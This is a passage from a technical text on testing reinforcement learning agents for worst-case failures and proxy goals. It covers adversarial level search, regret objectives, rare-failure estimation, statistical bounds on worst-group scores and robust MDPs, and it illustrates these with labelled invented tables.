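4. Run the agent in a batch of levels, then use the results to propose new levels that should score higher on the objective, and repeat.
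5. Run the agent again in the levels found, with fresh random seeds, because some of them will have scored badly by chance.

If $M(\pi,\theta)$ is the objective for policy $\pi$ in level $\theta$, and $\Theta$ is the set of permitted levels, the search tries to find

$$\theta^{*} = \arg\max_{\theta \in \Theta} M(\pi,\theta).$$

*Uncovering Surprising Behaviors in Reinforcement Learning via Worst-Case Analysis* (Ruderman, Everett and colleagues, 2019) applied this idea to a 3D game in which an agent searches a maze for a goal from a first-person view. Agents had recently matched human performance on average, but by optimizing the structure of the mazes, the researchers found surprisingly simple ones in which the agents failed to reach the goal. As with the simplified Atari games, these failures are hard to attribute to difficulty.

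The same mazes also defeated other agents, including some with very different network architectures. This suggests that the cause is something the agents share, perhaps their training mazes, rather than a quirk of one network. The evidence is weak on its own, though, because a very hard maze would also defeat every agent. It also doesn't show that the agents had learned a wrong goal, which a tester could only find out by looking at where they went instead. Because the same mazes defeat different agents, a tester could save money by searching with a cheap agent and then running an expensive one only in the worst mazes.

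Everett, Cobb and colleagues (2019), in *Optimising Worlds to Evaluate and Influence Reinforcement Learning Agents*, searched two other games. They trained a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses each game world into a short list of numbers and rebuilds the world from that list. Searching over these lists is easier than choosing every pixel. One of their two optimizers draws a batch of candidates, keeps the best and shifts the next batch towards them. The other fits a statistical model to the scores so far and uses it to choose the next world. They trained the autoencoder on worlds from a hand-written generator, so the search may not easily reach worlds unlike those.

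In Particle Racing, an agent drives laps of a track, and the episode ends if it drives off it. The search found a rare track with many sharp, unexpected corners, on which the agent consistently crashed and earned a reward of 0.13. On the best track found, which was roughly rectangular, the agent earned 0.99.

In Resource Harvest, four agents compete to gather resources, which grow back faster when other resources are nearby. The agents' average reward was 0.61, but it was 0.05 in the worst world found, where the resources are too far apart to speed up each other's regrowth. In the best world, where the agents earned 0.92, the resources are grouped together and there are no walls.

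The drop to 0.05 may show very little about the agents. A world where resources grow back slowly offers less to gather, so even perfect agents would earn less there. Everett and colleagues do not report the best achievable reward in either world. The racing result is a little more informative, since an agent can usually slow down for a sharp corner, but it also lacks a reference score.

### Finding rare failures

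Searches often work poorly when failures are very rare. If an agent fails once in 100,000 episodes, nearly every level the optimizer tries gets the same score, so the scores don't help it choose which level to try next. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) get around this in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* by learning from earlier versions of the same agent, which failed more often.

One of their tests uses a simulated humanoid that has to stand without falling, starting from a random pose. During training, they record each starting pose, how far training has progressed, and whether the humanoid falls. They train a network on these records to predict the probability of a fall. To test the finished agent, they draw many poses from the usual distribution, run the agent only from the pose with the highest predicted probability, and repeat until it falls. They do the same for a simulated car, counting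 any collision with a wall as a failure.

| Task | Episodes to find a failure at random | Episodes with the predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Driving | 1,000 | 5 |
| Humanoid | 110,000 | 33 |

These are medians over five agents for each task. To have a 95% chance of seeing a single fall by random testing, a tester would need about

$$\frac{\ln 20}{1/110{,}000} \approx 330{,}000$$

episodes, more than the agent's entire training. Random testing took 77 hours on average to find a failure, compared with 6 minutes for the guided search, plus 70 minutes to train the predictor.

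A guided search finds failures far more often than they occur in normal use, so its raw failure rate greatly overstates the risk. To correct for this, Uesato and colleagues accept a starting condition $x$ for testing with probability $\sqrt{f(x)}$, where $f(x)$ is the predicted probability of failure from $x$, and give any failure there a weight proportional to $1/\sqrt{f(x)}$. A start with a predicted probability of 0.01 is ten times as likely to be accepted as one with 0.0001, but a failure there counts a tenth as much. The weighted average is an unbiased estimate of the true failure rate, provided $f$ is never zero. For the humanoid, this method took 15,000 episodes to get within a factor of three of the true rate with 95% confidence, compared with 510,000 for random testing.

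This search draws all its levels from the ordinary distribution, so nobody can dismiss the failures as artefacts of strange levels. For the same reason, it would never find the moved coin in CoinRun. It also assumes that the finished agent fails in much the same ways as its earlier versions, which may not hold for a proxy goal. A half-trained mouse often misses the cheese because it gets stuck, while a skilled mouse may miss it because it has run to the corner. A predictor trained on the first kind of failure would pick out difficult mazes, which may have little to do with where the goals diverge.

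### Hard levels and levels where the goals diverge

A search for low scores may find levels that are just hard or odd, such as the harvest world with slow regrowth or the mazes with no route to the cheese, rather than levels that reveal a proxy goal. To address this, a tester can search for levels with high regret, search for levels where the agent does well on the proxy goal and badly on the intended one, or allow only small edits to normal levels.

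Searching on regret excludes levels where every policy does badly. *Worst-Case Discovery and Runtime Protection for RL-Based Network Controllers* (Hè, Jin and Apostolaki, 2026) uses this search to test three trained network controllers: Sage, which decides how fast to send data; Park, which assigns jobs to servers; and Pensieve, which chooses the quality of streamed video. A separate learning program varies conditions such as bandwidth over time, within limits set by the tester. It earns a reward when the controller does much worse than a reference policy under the same conditions. For Sage and Park, the reference is the best of several standard hand-written rules.

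In the conditions they found, Sage lost 63.8% of the achievable performance and Park lost 43.5%, compared with 1.7% and 0.3% in ordinary conditions. They also tried an earlier method that searches for conditions in which the controller does badly, regardless of how well it could have done. For Sage and Pensieve, even random sampling exposed larger gaps between actual and achievable performance than that method did. These results fairly directly support both the objection and the use of regret to answer it.

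Park's failures also had a clear pattern. When a few large jobs were followed by a stream of small ones, Park sent 97.3% of the small jobs to slow servers while fast servers sat idle. A simple rule that picks the server with the earliest completion time sent 81.1% of them to fast servers. Park had evidently learned a bad habit, since an untrained rule handled the same workload easily. Hè and colleagues did not test whether this habit amounts to a proxy goal.

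Some evidence suggests that searching for high regret can find levels where the goals diverge. In the mouse mazes, Abdel Sadek and colleagues found that regret-based methods for choosing training levels picked distinguishing levels more often than chance would, except in Keys and Chests when the method used one of the rougher estimates of regret. But the search can also find levels where no agent could know what to do. When Beukman and colleagues gave such a method the exact regret for each level, it ended up choosing almost only T-shaped mazes with a hidden goal. A tester would first have to subtract the regret that no agent could avoid.

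Because a missing skill can also cause high regret, a tester who suspects a particular proxy may prefer to search for it directly. An obvious objective is the agent's proxy return minus its intended return, but this rewards levels where the intended goal is out of reach. A better one uses regret for both goals:

$$M(\pi,\theta) = G^{R}(\pi;\theta) - G^{\tilde R}(\pi;\theta).$$

This objective is high when the agent falls far short on the intended goal $R$ but does nearly as well as possible on the proxy goal $\tilde R$. The table compares the objectives in five invented mazes, where reaching the corner is the suspected proxy goal and rewards are not discounted. The mouse misses the cheese in all five mazes, so a search for the lowest return could not choose between them.

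| What happens | Intended regret | Proxy return minus intended return | Intended regret minus proxy regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both goals are reachable and the mouse runs to the corner | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The cheese is walled off and the mouse runs to the corner | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Both goals are reachable but the mouse gets stuck | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| The cheese and the corner are both walled off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
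| Both goals are reachable and the mouse runs to a dish | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Only the difference between the two regrets singles out the first maze. A search this specific misses a mouse with a different wrong goal, as the last row shows. Everett and colleagues designed their search to accept any measure of the agents' behaviour, so using this difference as the objective would take little extra work, though they did not try it.

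To search by small edits, the tester starts from a normal level where the agent succeeds and changes one thing at a time, such as the position of the cheese or a single wall, until the agent fails. This produces two nearly identical levels, one that the agent passes and one that it fails, and the difference between them is a strong hint about the cause of the failure. The original level also serves as a matched level for checking the agent's skill.

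A small edit can still change a level a lot. One extra wall may seal off the cheese, so the tester needs to check that each edited level is solvable. Moving the coin in CoinRun is a single edit, but it produces a level unlike any in training. The number of possible edits also grows quickly with the number of squares changed. On a 13-by-13 grid, there are 169 ways to switch one square between wall and open floor, 14,196 ways to switch two and about 790,000 ways to switch three.

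The edits should change the level rather than the agent's observations. Hè and colleagues point out that directly altering the 69 numbers Sage receives can create impossible combinations, such as heavy packet loss on an uncongested link. A failure on such an input is weak evidence of how Sage would behave on a real network.

When the proxy is unknown, regret is the best of these objectives to start with because it doesn't require a list of suspected proxies. Small edits to the levels found this way can help explain the failures. Once a pattern suggests a particular proxy, the tester can search for that proxy directly.

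Some flaws can be found without looking for low scores. In *Beyond Value*, Lam, Tabatabai and colleagues (2022) studied an agent that plans several moves ahead in a strategy game. They asked AI researchers to write rules that the agent's predictions should never break, such as that a base cannot regain health. A database then returned every prediction that broke a rule, and the participants found previously unknown flaws. Breaking a rule is a mistake no matter how hard the level is. The method works only for agents that plan using states people can read, so it can't be used on an ordinary trained policy like the mouse's.

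### Turning a bad level into a variant

A search returns individual levels, but a worst-variant score is computed over a set of levels that share a property. The tester therefore has to guess the property from the levels found, generate new levels that have it, and score the agent on those. If the agent does well on the new levels, the guess was wrong or the original failure was a fluke.

Hè and colleagues partly automated the first step. They compared the controller's decisions with the reference's at each point in the bad scenarios and had a program summarize the risky situations as simple rules. One rule for Park describes a small job arriving when a particular slow server has a backlog and a particular fast server has room. A tester could turn that rule into a variant and generate many workloads that fit it.

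A tester needs several different bad levels to explain several different failures, but an optimizer that keeps improving on its best result may return a hundred versions of the same maze. Hè and colleagues therefore search for a varied set of scenarios. They also add rules that correct the controller's behaviour in the situations already found, then search again. The later rounds can expose weaknesses that more severe weaknesses had hidden.

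### When a search finds nothing

A bad level is proof that the agent can fail there, but it is much harder to interpret a search that comes back empty. Hè and colleagues give a bound that helps to explain why. Let $G_{\text{found}}$ be the true regret in the scenario the search returns and $G_{\max}$ the highest regret in any permitted scenario. Then

$$G_{\text{found}} \;\leq\; G_{\max} \;\leq\; G_{\text{found}} + \varepsilon + \delta,$$

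where $\varepsilon$ is how far the search fell short of the best value of its own objective, and $\delta$ is how far the reference policy falls short of the best policy in the worst scenario. The lower bound is useful because a tester who finds a gap of 40% knows that the worst gap is at least that large. But nobody usually knows $\varepsilon$ or $\delta$, so the upper bound gives no reassurance. If the search finds no gap, all that follows is that the worst gap is at least zero.

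Random testing can easily miss the humanoid's failures. At the median failure rate, a tester who ran 100,000 random episodes would have a 40% chance of seeing no falls. Uesato and colleagues compared 50 versions of the humanoid, and 36 never fell during random testing. The guided method could still tell them apart, and the version it selected was more than three times as reliable as the one random testing selected.

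A targeted search can also miss failures that random testing would find. Uesato and colleagues reran every starting pose that had caused a fall during training. This usually found failures much faster than random testing, but it found none for one of the five humanoids, even though random testing showed that the agent could still fall. The agent had learned to handle those particular poses without becoming reliable in general.

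A tester can check how much an empty search result shows by running the same search on an agent with a known flaw. This agent could be a program that always runs to the corner, or one that does so only when the cheese is far away. The tester then counts how many episodes the search takes to expose the flaw. If the search misses it, finding nothing in the real agent shows very little. If the search finds the planted flaw quickly every time but finds nothing in the real agent, there is some reason to believe that the real agent doesn't have a flaw of that kind.

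When a search finds no bad variants, that result also applies only to the levels the search could build. For a single maze, a tester can check every cheese position, as Abdel Sadek and colleagues did with their 122 levels, and rule out any position in that maze where the mouse fails. But a search that moves only the cheese and the walls cannot reveal that a mouse prefers dishes.

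## Estimating the worst score from finite levels and episodes

A level can look bad because the agent happened to fail in the few episodes the tester ran there. Suppose an agent solves each of 1,000 levels 90% of the time, and the tester runs 10 episodes in each. The chance of 5 or fewer successes in any one level is

$$\sum_{k=0}^{5}\binom{10}{k}\,0.9^{k}\,0.1^{10-k} \approx 0.0016,$$

so about 1.6 of the 1,000 levels should show 5 or fewer successes. The worst level will probably look like 50% or less, although every level is equally easy for this agent. Even with 100 episodes per level, the lowest observed rate will usually be 80% or less.

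The error always goes in this direction. Let $s_i$ be the agent's true score in level $i$ and $\hat s_i$ the score the tester observes. The lowest observed score can't be higher than any particular $\hat s_i$, so its expected value can't be higher than any particular $s_i$:

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[\min_j \hat s_j\bigr] \;\leq\; \min_i s_i .$$

Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, studied the same effect in measures of how much a classifier's performance varies across groups of people. They simulated 5,000 people split evenly into 5 to 150 groups. Every measure they tried, including the gap between the best and worst groups, was too large on average, even when all the groups had the same true accuracy. The error grew with the number of groups because each group became smaller.

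Dividing the same number of episodes among more variants tends to lower the worst observed score, even if the agent performs equally well on all of them. Suppose an agent's true success rate is 90% on every variant and the tester has 5,000 episodes to run. The lowest observed score should be about 89% with 5 variants of 1,000 episodes each, and about 78% with 100 variants of 50 episodes each.

### Running the worst levels again

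Rutherford and colleagues avoid most of this error by scoring the worst levels on new episodes. Their procedure has five steps:

1. Sample 10,000 random levels, keeping only solvable ones.
2. Run the agent for 10 episodes in each level.
3. Select the $\alpha$% of levels with the lowest success rates.
4. Run the agent again in the selected levels.
5. Report the mean success rate from the new episodes alone.

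The result estimates the conditional value at risk (CVaR), which here is the mean score over the worst $\alpha$% of levels. When $\alpha$ is 1, the tester reruns 100 levels. If the rerun also uses 10 episodes per level, it adds 1,000 episodes to the original 100,000.

Gilewicz, Galus and Wojdas (2026), in *Is It the Curriculum or Just the Easy Start?*, show how much the rerun matters. They compare 14 ways of choosing training terrain for five simulated four-legged robots, and run each robot on every test terrain in two sets of four episodes. They rank the terrains on one set and score them on the other, then swap the sets and average the results.

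A simulation tested the method on 2,000 levels that all had a true success rate of 0.5. Ranking and scoring the levels on the same four episodes gave 0.19 for the worst quarter. Chance alone would produce this score, because about 6% of levels show no successes and 25% show one, so the worst quarter consists entirely of such levels. Scoring on separate episodes gave 0.49.

The rerun score is usually too high, but by less than the original score is too low. The rerun measures the selected levels fairly, but some of them won't really be among the worst because they were selected after only a few episodes. The true mean of the selected levels is therefore at least as high as that of the worst $\alpha$%. On average, the correct figure for the sampled levels lies between the original score and the rerun score. If the two scores are far apart, the tester needs more episodes per level to make the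 selection.

If neither the agent nor the environment involves chance, every run of a level gives the same result, so a rerun adds no information. The tester should instead test the agent on new levels that resemble the ones where it scored badly.

### Methods that look alike on average

Rutherford and colleagues found that training methods with similar average scores differed greatly on the worst levels. In JaxNav, the robot navigation task, all the methods had similar success rates over the full set of levels, but agents trained on highly learnable levels did better than those from the other practical methods over a wide range of smaller values of $\alpha$. In Minigrid, a set of simple mazes, most methods performed about equally on hand-designed test levels, but training on highly learnable levels did clearly better on the worst random levels.

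However, the tail depends on which levels the tester samples. When Rutherford and colleagues cut the maximum number of walls in the Minigrid mazes from 60 to 30, the methods performed about equally even in the worst levels.

*An Optimisation Framework for Unsupervised Environment Design* (2025) applies the same procedure to agents from 10 training runs per method. In Minigrid, its own training method improved the average solve rate only when it selected levels by learnability. But on the worst levels, the version that selected levels by regret performed far better than every other method. The best version therefore depended on whether it was chosen by average or worst-level results. In two other environments, the worst-level and ordinary results roughly agreed.

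The average and worst-quarter rankings also mostly agreed for the four-legged robots. On four of the five robots, every method in the leading group on the worst quarter of terrains was also in the leading group on average. The drop from the average to the worst quarter varied a lot between robots. Training on uniformly random terrain gave an average success rate of 20.9% on the Barkour robot, but 13.4% on the worst quarter. On a robot called W01-TEK, the figures were 84.5% and 84.6%. The true success rate on the worst quarter can't be higher than the average, so the 0.1-point difference is noise. W01-TEK's failures seem to be spread fairly evenly over the terrains, although ranking terrains on four episodes is too rough to rule out a few bad ones.

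### How the tail can hide a rare failure

CVaR is itself an average, so a rare group of bad levels can disappear into it. Suppose an agent always fails in 0.1% of levels and solves the rest 90% of the time. In a sample of 10,000 levels, about 10 are hopeless. The worst 1% consists of those 10 and 90 ordinary levels that happened to look bad, and in the rerun the agent solves the ordinary ones 90% of the time as usual. The mean is

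$$\frac{10 \times 0 + 90 \times 0.9}{100} = 0.81 .$$

| Levels included | Mean success rate |
|---|---|
| All levels | 0.899 |
| Worst 10% | 0.891 |
| Worst 1% | 0.81 |
| Worst 0.1% | 0 |

A tester who reported only the worst 1% would make the agent seem slightly less reliable in hard levels, when it never succeeds in some of them. Reporting several values of $\alpha$ helps, but nobody knows beforehand how rare the bad group is. Checking the rerun level by level is more useful, because the agent will fail all 20 episodes in each of the 10 levels it cannot solve, but will almost certainly succeed at least once in an ordinary level.

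### When to sample at random and when to build a variant

A random sample of levels may miss a rare group. As with the humanoid's rare falls, the number of random levels needed for a 95% chance of at least one example is about 3 divided by the group's share of levels. For a group that makes up 0.1% of levels, this is about 3,000. A tester who samples 1,000 has a 37% chance of missing the group.

Measuring a group's success rate to within about 10 percentage points takes up to 100 levels from that group. If the group makes up about one level in 1,000, finding that many by random sampling would require about 100,000 levels. A tester who can write a generator for the group needs only the 100. Random sampling never produces some levels, such as those with the moved coin in CoinRun.

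Sagawa and colleagues had the same choice with their classifiers. They could balance the Waterbirds test set because they made the pictures themselves, but they note that they couldn't generate more rare examples for their other datasets. For MultiNLI, in which a model decides whether one sentence follows from or contradicts another, they put 50% of the sentence pairs in the training set instead of the usual 90% or so, which left more examples of the rare groups for testing.

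So a tester should build every variant that a suspected proxy goal suggests, with enough levels in each to score it separately. Random sampling is better for looking for failures nobody suspected and for estimating how often they occur in ordinary use. As with the balanced Waterbirds test set, an average over built variants estimates ordinary performance only if the tester weights each variant by how often it occurs in ordinary use.

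The tester also has to divide the available episodes between levels. If an agent's success rate varies between levels with variance $\sigma_b^2$, and its results within a level vary with average variance $\sigma_w^2$, then the mean over $n$ levels with $m$ episodes each has variance

$$\frac{\sigma_b^2}{n} + \frac{\sigma_w^2}{nm}.$$

For a fixed total of $nm$ episodes, the standard error of a variant's estimated score is smallest when each level gets one episode. Suppose an agent always solves half the levels in a variant and always fails the rest. Running 10 episodes in each of 100 levels gives a standard error of 5 points, compared with 1.6 points for one episode in each of 1,000 levels. Repeated episodes help identify the levels where the agent does badly, but a tester who counts them as independent evidence about the variant will be overconfident.

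### Worst cases over subpopulations of a given size

A tester can estimate a tail without running each level several times or listing every group. In *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations*, Li, Namkoong and Xia (2024) ask the tester to choose a set of attributes $Z$ and a minimum size $\alpha$. They then look for the worst average loss over all subpopulations defined by those attributes that make up at least $\alpha$ of the data. For mazes, $Z$ might be the number of walls and the distance from the cheese to the corner.

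If $\mu(Z)$ is the expected loss for cases with attributes $Z$, the worst average loss is

$$W_\alpha = \min_{\eta}\Bigl\{\eta + \frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[\max(\mu(Z)-\eta,\,0)\bigr]\Bigr\}.$$

The best $\eta$ is the cutoff that separates the worst share $\alpha$ from the rest, so $W_\alpha$ is the CVaR of the expected loss. Suppose $Z$ identifies the hopeless levels in the example and the loss is the failure rate. For the worst 1%, $\eta$ is 0.1 and the formula gives a failure rate of $0.1 + 0.001 \times 0.9 / 0.01 = 0.19$, which matches the success rate of 0.81.

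Li and colleagues estimate $\mu(Z)$ because it can't be observed directly. They divide the data into parts, set one aside, and train a model on the others to predict loss from the attributes. They then select the cases with the highest predicted losses in the part they set aside, and correct those predictions using the actual losses. The result is essentially the average actual loss among the selected cases. They repeat this with each part in turn and average the results. As in the rerun, the data used to select the bad cases is separate from the data used to score them.

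The method works with one episode per level because the model learns from levels with similar attributes. But it can only find failures related to the attributes the tester chose.

Li and colleagues suggest setting $\alpha$ to the share of the smallest group that matters. For example, someone may want a model that sets doses of warfarin, a blood thinner, to predict well for patients of every race aged 50 or over. The smallest of these groups makes up 5% of patients, so they would use 5%. The bounds on the estimation error grow in proportion to $1/\alpha$, so they become loose when $\alpha$ is very small.

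A tester without a particular subpopulation size in mind can choose the lowest acceptable score and find the smallest $\alpha$ at which the agent still meets it. For example, the agent with hopeless levels scores at least 0.85 on every subpopulation that makes up 1.8% or more of the levels. This guarantee doesn't cover smaller groups, on which the agent could score much lower.

### Confidence bounds for small groups and many groups

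The worst group is often small, so its score is less certain than the average. In one comparison by Sagawa and colleagues, an ordinarily trained network had an average accuracy of 94.9% on the celebrity portraits and a worst-group accuracy of 47.8%. The standard deviation from the limited number of test images was 0.2 points for the average and 3.7 points for the worst group, about what a group of 180 images would give.

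For scores that count successes, the Wilson interval is a good default. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) uses it for the accuracy of medical models in subgroups. If $\hat p$ is the observed success rate in $n$ levels, with one episode each, the interval is

$$\frac{\hat p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}},$$

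where $z$ is 1.96 for 95% confidence. An agent that solves 45 of 50 levels has an interval from 79% to 96%. If it solves all 50, the interval runs from 93% to 100%, whereas the simpler textbook formula would give an interval of zero width.

With many variants, at least one of the intervals will probably be wrong. If a tester computes separate 95% intervals for 20 variants, the chance that at least one misses the true score is about 64%. The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted error by the number of variants, so the tester computes each of the 20 intervals at 99.75% confidence. For the agent that solved 45 of 50 levels, the corrected interval is 71% to 97%.

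These intervals also give a bound on the worst score. If the true score $s_v$ of every variant $v$ lies between its lower limit $L_v$ and its upper limit $U_v$, then

$$\min_v L_v \;\leq\; \min_v s_v \;\leq\; \min_v U_v .$$

The tester doesn't need to know which variant is truly the worst.

Bonferroni bounds are wider than necessary when variants overlap, for example when "cheese far from the corner" lies inside "cheese away from the corner". In *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, Cherian and Candès (2023) handle overlapping groups with the bootstrap, which resamples the data with replacement many times to see how much a result varies. In each resample, they rescale each group's deviation for group size and take the largest. They use the 95th percentile of these largest deviations to set a bound for every group at once.

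They tried it on a method for predicting ranges that should contain the true value 90% of the time. With 4,000 data points, they bounded the method's success rate on 1,275 overlapping intervals of the input. They could state with 95% confidence that no interval of length 1 had a rate below 80.2%, and none of length 2 below 83.0%. Their bounds become loose for very small groups because there is too little data.

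A tester who only wants a list of suspicious variants can accept more false alarms. Cherian and Candès checked 58 overlapping groups of defendants for unusually high false positive rates in COMPAS, a program that predicts reoffending, and limited the expected share of false alarms among the flagged groups to 10%. *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) develops another method with the same aim. Limiting this share suits exploratory testing, where a tester can check each flagged variant on new levels, but it isn't enough to show that all the variants are acceptable.

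Resampling the lowest score directly is unreliable. In 1,000 simulations of 100 equally accurate groups, Lum and colleagues used the bootstrap to build 95% intervals for the variance in accuracy between groups. None of the intervals contained the true value, because resampling adds a second layer of noise to the noise already in the data. After they corrected for both layers, more than 99% did. They derived the correction for the variance, not the minimum, but a resampled minimum has the same problem.

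A tester who can't get more data for a very small group can also use information from the other groups. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (2024) reports reliable estimates for groups with fewer than 25 observations. This kind of model has to assume that groups with shared properties perform similarly, so it could hide the isolated failure the tester is looking for. A tester who has a level generator would do better to generate more levels.

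### Differences between training runs

All these bounds describe one trained agent. A second agent trained by the same procedure may have a different worst variant, just as agents trained on the yellow line learned to rely on different colour grids. In the invented example below, two runs produce a mouse that seeks the corner, and two produce a mouse that seeks the dish.

| Run | Cheese on the dish, away from the corner | Cheese in the corner, dish elsewhere | Worst variant of this run |
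|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 4 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Mean | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.075 |

The score is 0.50 if the tester averages the runs before looking for the worst variant, but 0.075 if the tester finds each run's worst variant and then averages those scores. Apart from rounding, the second figure cannot be higher than the first, and a large gap means that different runs fail in different variants. For someone who will use one of these agents, 0.50 is misleading because each agent fails almost completely in some variant.

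Rutherford and colleagues calculate CVaR separately for each run and then average the results, so each agent faces its own worst levels. When they compare two methods level by level, they average over runs first. Gilewicz and colleagues also average over runs, using 40 episodes per level from five runs, and calculate how far apart two identical policies would appear by chance. On a level with a true success rate of one half, the expected difference is about 9 percentage points. Averaging over runs helps find levels that a method handles badly in general, but it would hide the pattern in the table.

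Scores can vary so much between runs that comparing means reveals little about which method is better. On the W01-TEK robot, one method averaged 70.3% with a standard deviation of 26.4 points over five runs, while another averaged 90.2% with a standard deviation of 0.7. Gilewicz and colleagues included the first method in the leading group but not the second. The top method scored 91.2%, and the first method's scores varied too much for a statistical test to show that it was worse. They note that being in this group doesn't show that a method is as good as the best.

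Estimates of how many runs are enough vary. *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2021) finds that bootstrap intervals are too narrow with 3 runs but work well with 10 for the median and the interquartile mean. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives an example in which several intervals based on 10 runs missed the true mean, and about 20 runs were needed for accurate bootstrap intervals. *Position* (2024), a critique of reinforcement learning benchmarks, estimates that reliable comparisons would take at least 20 to 50 times more computing. It also finds that giving more weight to unfavourable environments makes overall performance harder to estimate, a problem that may also affect worst-case scores.

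The interquartile mean is a poor choice here, even though it needs fewer runs, because it discards the top and bottom quarters of the scores. If 2 of 10 runs fail completely in a variant and the others score 0.9, the interquartile mean is 0.9 and the ordinary mean is 0.72. Listing every run's score would be better still, since ten numbers take up little space.

### A sample results table

The invented results below are for one mouse, chosen from ten training runs before testing. It played one episode in each of 200 solvable mazes per variant. The intervals use the Bonferroni correction for five variants, and the last column gives the lowest and highest scores among all ten runs.

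| Position of the cheese | Mazes solved | 95% interval, all variants together | Went to the empty corner instead | Range over ten runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the corner | 99% | 95–100% | – | 97–100% |
| Near the corner | 97% | 92–99% | 1% | 93–99% |
| Middle distance | 95% | 89–98% | 4% | 81–97% |
| Far away, few walls | 62% | 53–70% | 35% | 12–88% |
| Far away, many walls | 58% | 49–67% | 36% | 9–86% |

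| Summary | Score |
|---|---|
| Average over ordinary mazes | 98% |
| Worst 1% of ordinary mazes, rerun | 40% |
| Worst variant, rerun on 200 new mazes | 61% (54–67%) |
| Worst variant after averaging the ten runs | 52% |
| Average of each run's own worst variant | 46% |

The intervals for the two far variants overlap, so the tester can't tell which one is worse. The true worst score is still likely to be between 49% and 67%. In most of the failures, the agent goes to the empty corner, and the extra walls make little difference.

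A table of this kind should come with at least the following information:

- how the tester defined each variant, whether before or after seeing results, and how many other variants the tester tried and left out
- the number of levels in each variant, the number of episodes per level, and how the tester checked that the levels were solvable
- the score in every variant, with its baseline, its best achievable value and an interval that allows for the number of variants
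- the proxy score and the score in matched levels where the goals agree
- the worst variant's score on data that played no part in selecting it
- the number of training runs, each run's worst score, and how the tester chose any single agent that the table describes

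## Training against the worst variant and keeping the test valid

A developer who finds a variant where an agent does badly will usually want to train the agent on it. Some methods choose the environments throughout training to improve the agent's worst result instead of its average. These methods can remove the failures that worst-variant testing exposes. But after training on a variant, an agent may do well on it for reasons that don't carry over to other variants, so that variant becomes a weaker test.

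### Robust Markov decision processes

The standard model of reinforcement learning is the Markov decision process. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chi, Chen and Wei, 2025) defines it by its states, actions, rewards, discount factor and transition rule. The transition rule $P(s' \mid s,a)$ gives the probability that the environment moves to state $s'$ when the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$.

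A robust Markov decision process replaces the single transition rule with an uncertainty set $\mathcal{U}$ of possible rules. A policy's score is its expected return under the worst of them:

$$V_{\text{robust}}(\pi) = \min_{P \in \mathcal{U}} V(\pi; P).$$

Distributionally robust reinforcement learning looks for the policy with the highest score of this kind.

One common uncertainty set contains every rule that is close to the original. Satheesh, Powell and Aggarwal (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Self Paced Curriculum Reinforcement Learning*, allow any distribution of next states within a distance $\epsilon$ of the original one, for every state and action. In Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, agents trained with a small $\epsilon$ failed under added noise, while those trained with a large $\epsilon$ became too cautious to do well. The researchers therefore start with a small $\epsilon$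 and enlarge it as the agent learns to cope. Over several tasks, this raised returns under perturbation by an average of 24.1% compared with fixed values of $\epsilon$ and simpler schedules for changing it.

A set of this kind can still leave out the variants that matter for goal misgeneralization. Satheesh and colleagues measure distance by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is infinite if the new rule allows a next state that was impossible under the original. In a maze where each move has only one possible result, a set of any finite size therefore contains only the original rule. The set also keeps the starting state fixed, but moving the cheese changes the starting state, not the rule for how the mouse moves. A mouse could therefore be perfectly robust by this definition and still run to the empty corner. A tester who reports this robustness should state the distance measure, the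 size of the set and what the set holds fixed.

### When the worst case matches no real variant

Researchers usually assume that the uncertainty set is rectangular. A rectangular set starts from a separate list of possible next-state distributions for each state and action, $\mathcal{U}_{s,a}$, and contains every way of picking one item from each list:

$$\mathcal{U} = \prod_{s,a} \mathcal{U}_{s,a}.$$

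What happens in one state then places no limit on what can happen in another. This makes the worst case easy to calculate, because a program can find the worst distribution for each state and action separately and work backwards through the values of the states:

$$Q_{\text{robust}}(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma \min_{p \in \mathcal{U}_{s,a}} \sum_{s'} p(s')\, V_{\text{robust}}(s').$$

The disadvantage is that the separate worst cases may never occur together. Suppose a delivery robot's route crosses two bridges, exactly one of which is icy, and the robot gets across an icy bridge half the time. A detour succeeds 40% of the time in any weather.

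| Environment | Success by the bridges | Success by the detour |
|---|---|---|
| First bridge icy | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Second bridge icy | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Both bridges icy (only in the rectangular set) | 0.25 | 0.40 |

The bridges are the better route in both real variants. But the rectangular set also contains an environment where both bridges are icy, so a robust training method would choose the detour. The gap between the real variants and the worst member of the rectangular set grows with the length of the task. With ten bridges, only one of them icy in each real variant, the robot would cross successfully half the time in every real variant, but only about once in 1,000 attempts in the worst member of the set, where all ten are icy.

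The same problem occurs in mazes. If the left corridor is blocked in one maze and the right corridor in another, a rectangular set built from the two mazes also contains one where both corridors are blocked. No policy can reach the cheese in that maze, so all policies tie for the worst return, as they do when a test includes an unsolvable maze.

A rectangular worst case is still useful as a lower bound. If the set contains all the real variants, the agent's worst real score can't be below its worst score over the set, so a high worst-case score is reassuring. A low one is hard to interpret because it may come from an environment the agent could never meet. To measure a worst-variant score, the tester should instead use a single real variant throughout each episode.

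### Training on a finite list of groups

The uncertainty set can also be a short list of environments, which is closest to the groups in Waterbirds. *Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Chute Mapping* (Liu, Iloglu and colleagues, 2025) uses such a list in simulations of Amazon's sorting warehouses. Robots carry packages to chutes, and each chute serves one destination at a time. If a destination has too few chutes, its surplus packages go round again. A learned policy decides how many chutes each destination gets. The groups are patterns of package arrivals, such as those typical of certain weeks of the year.

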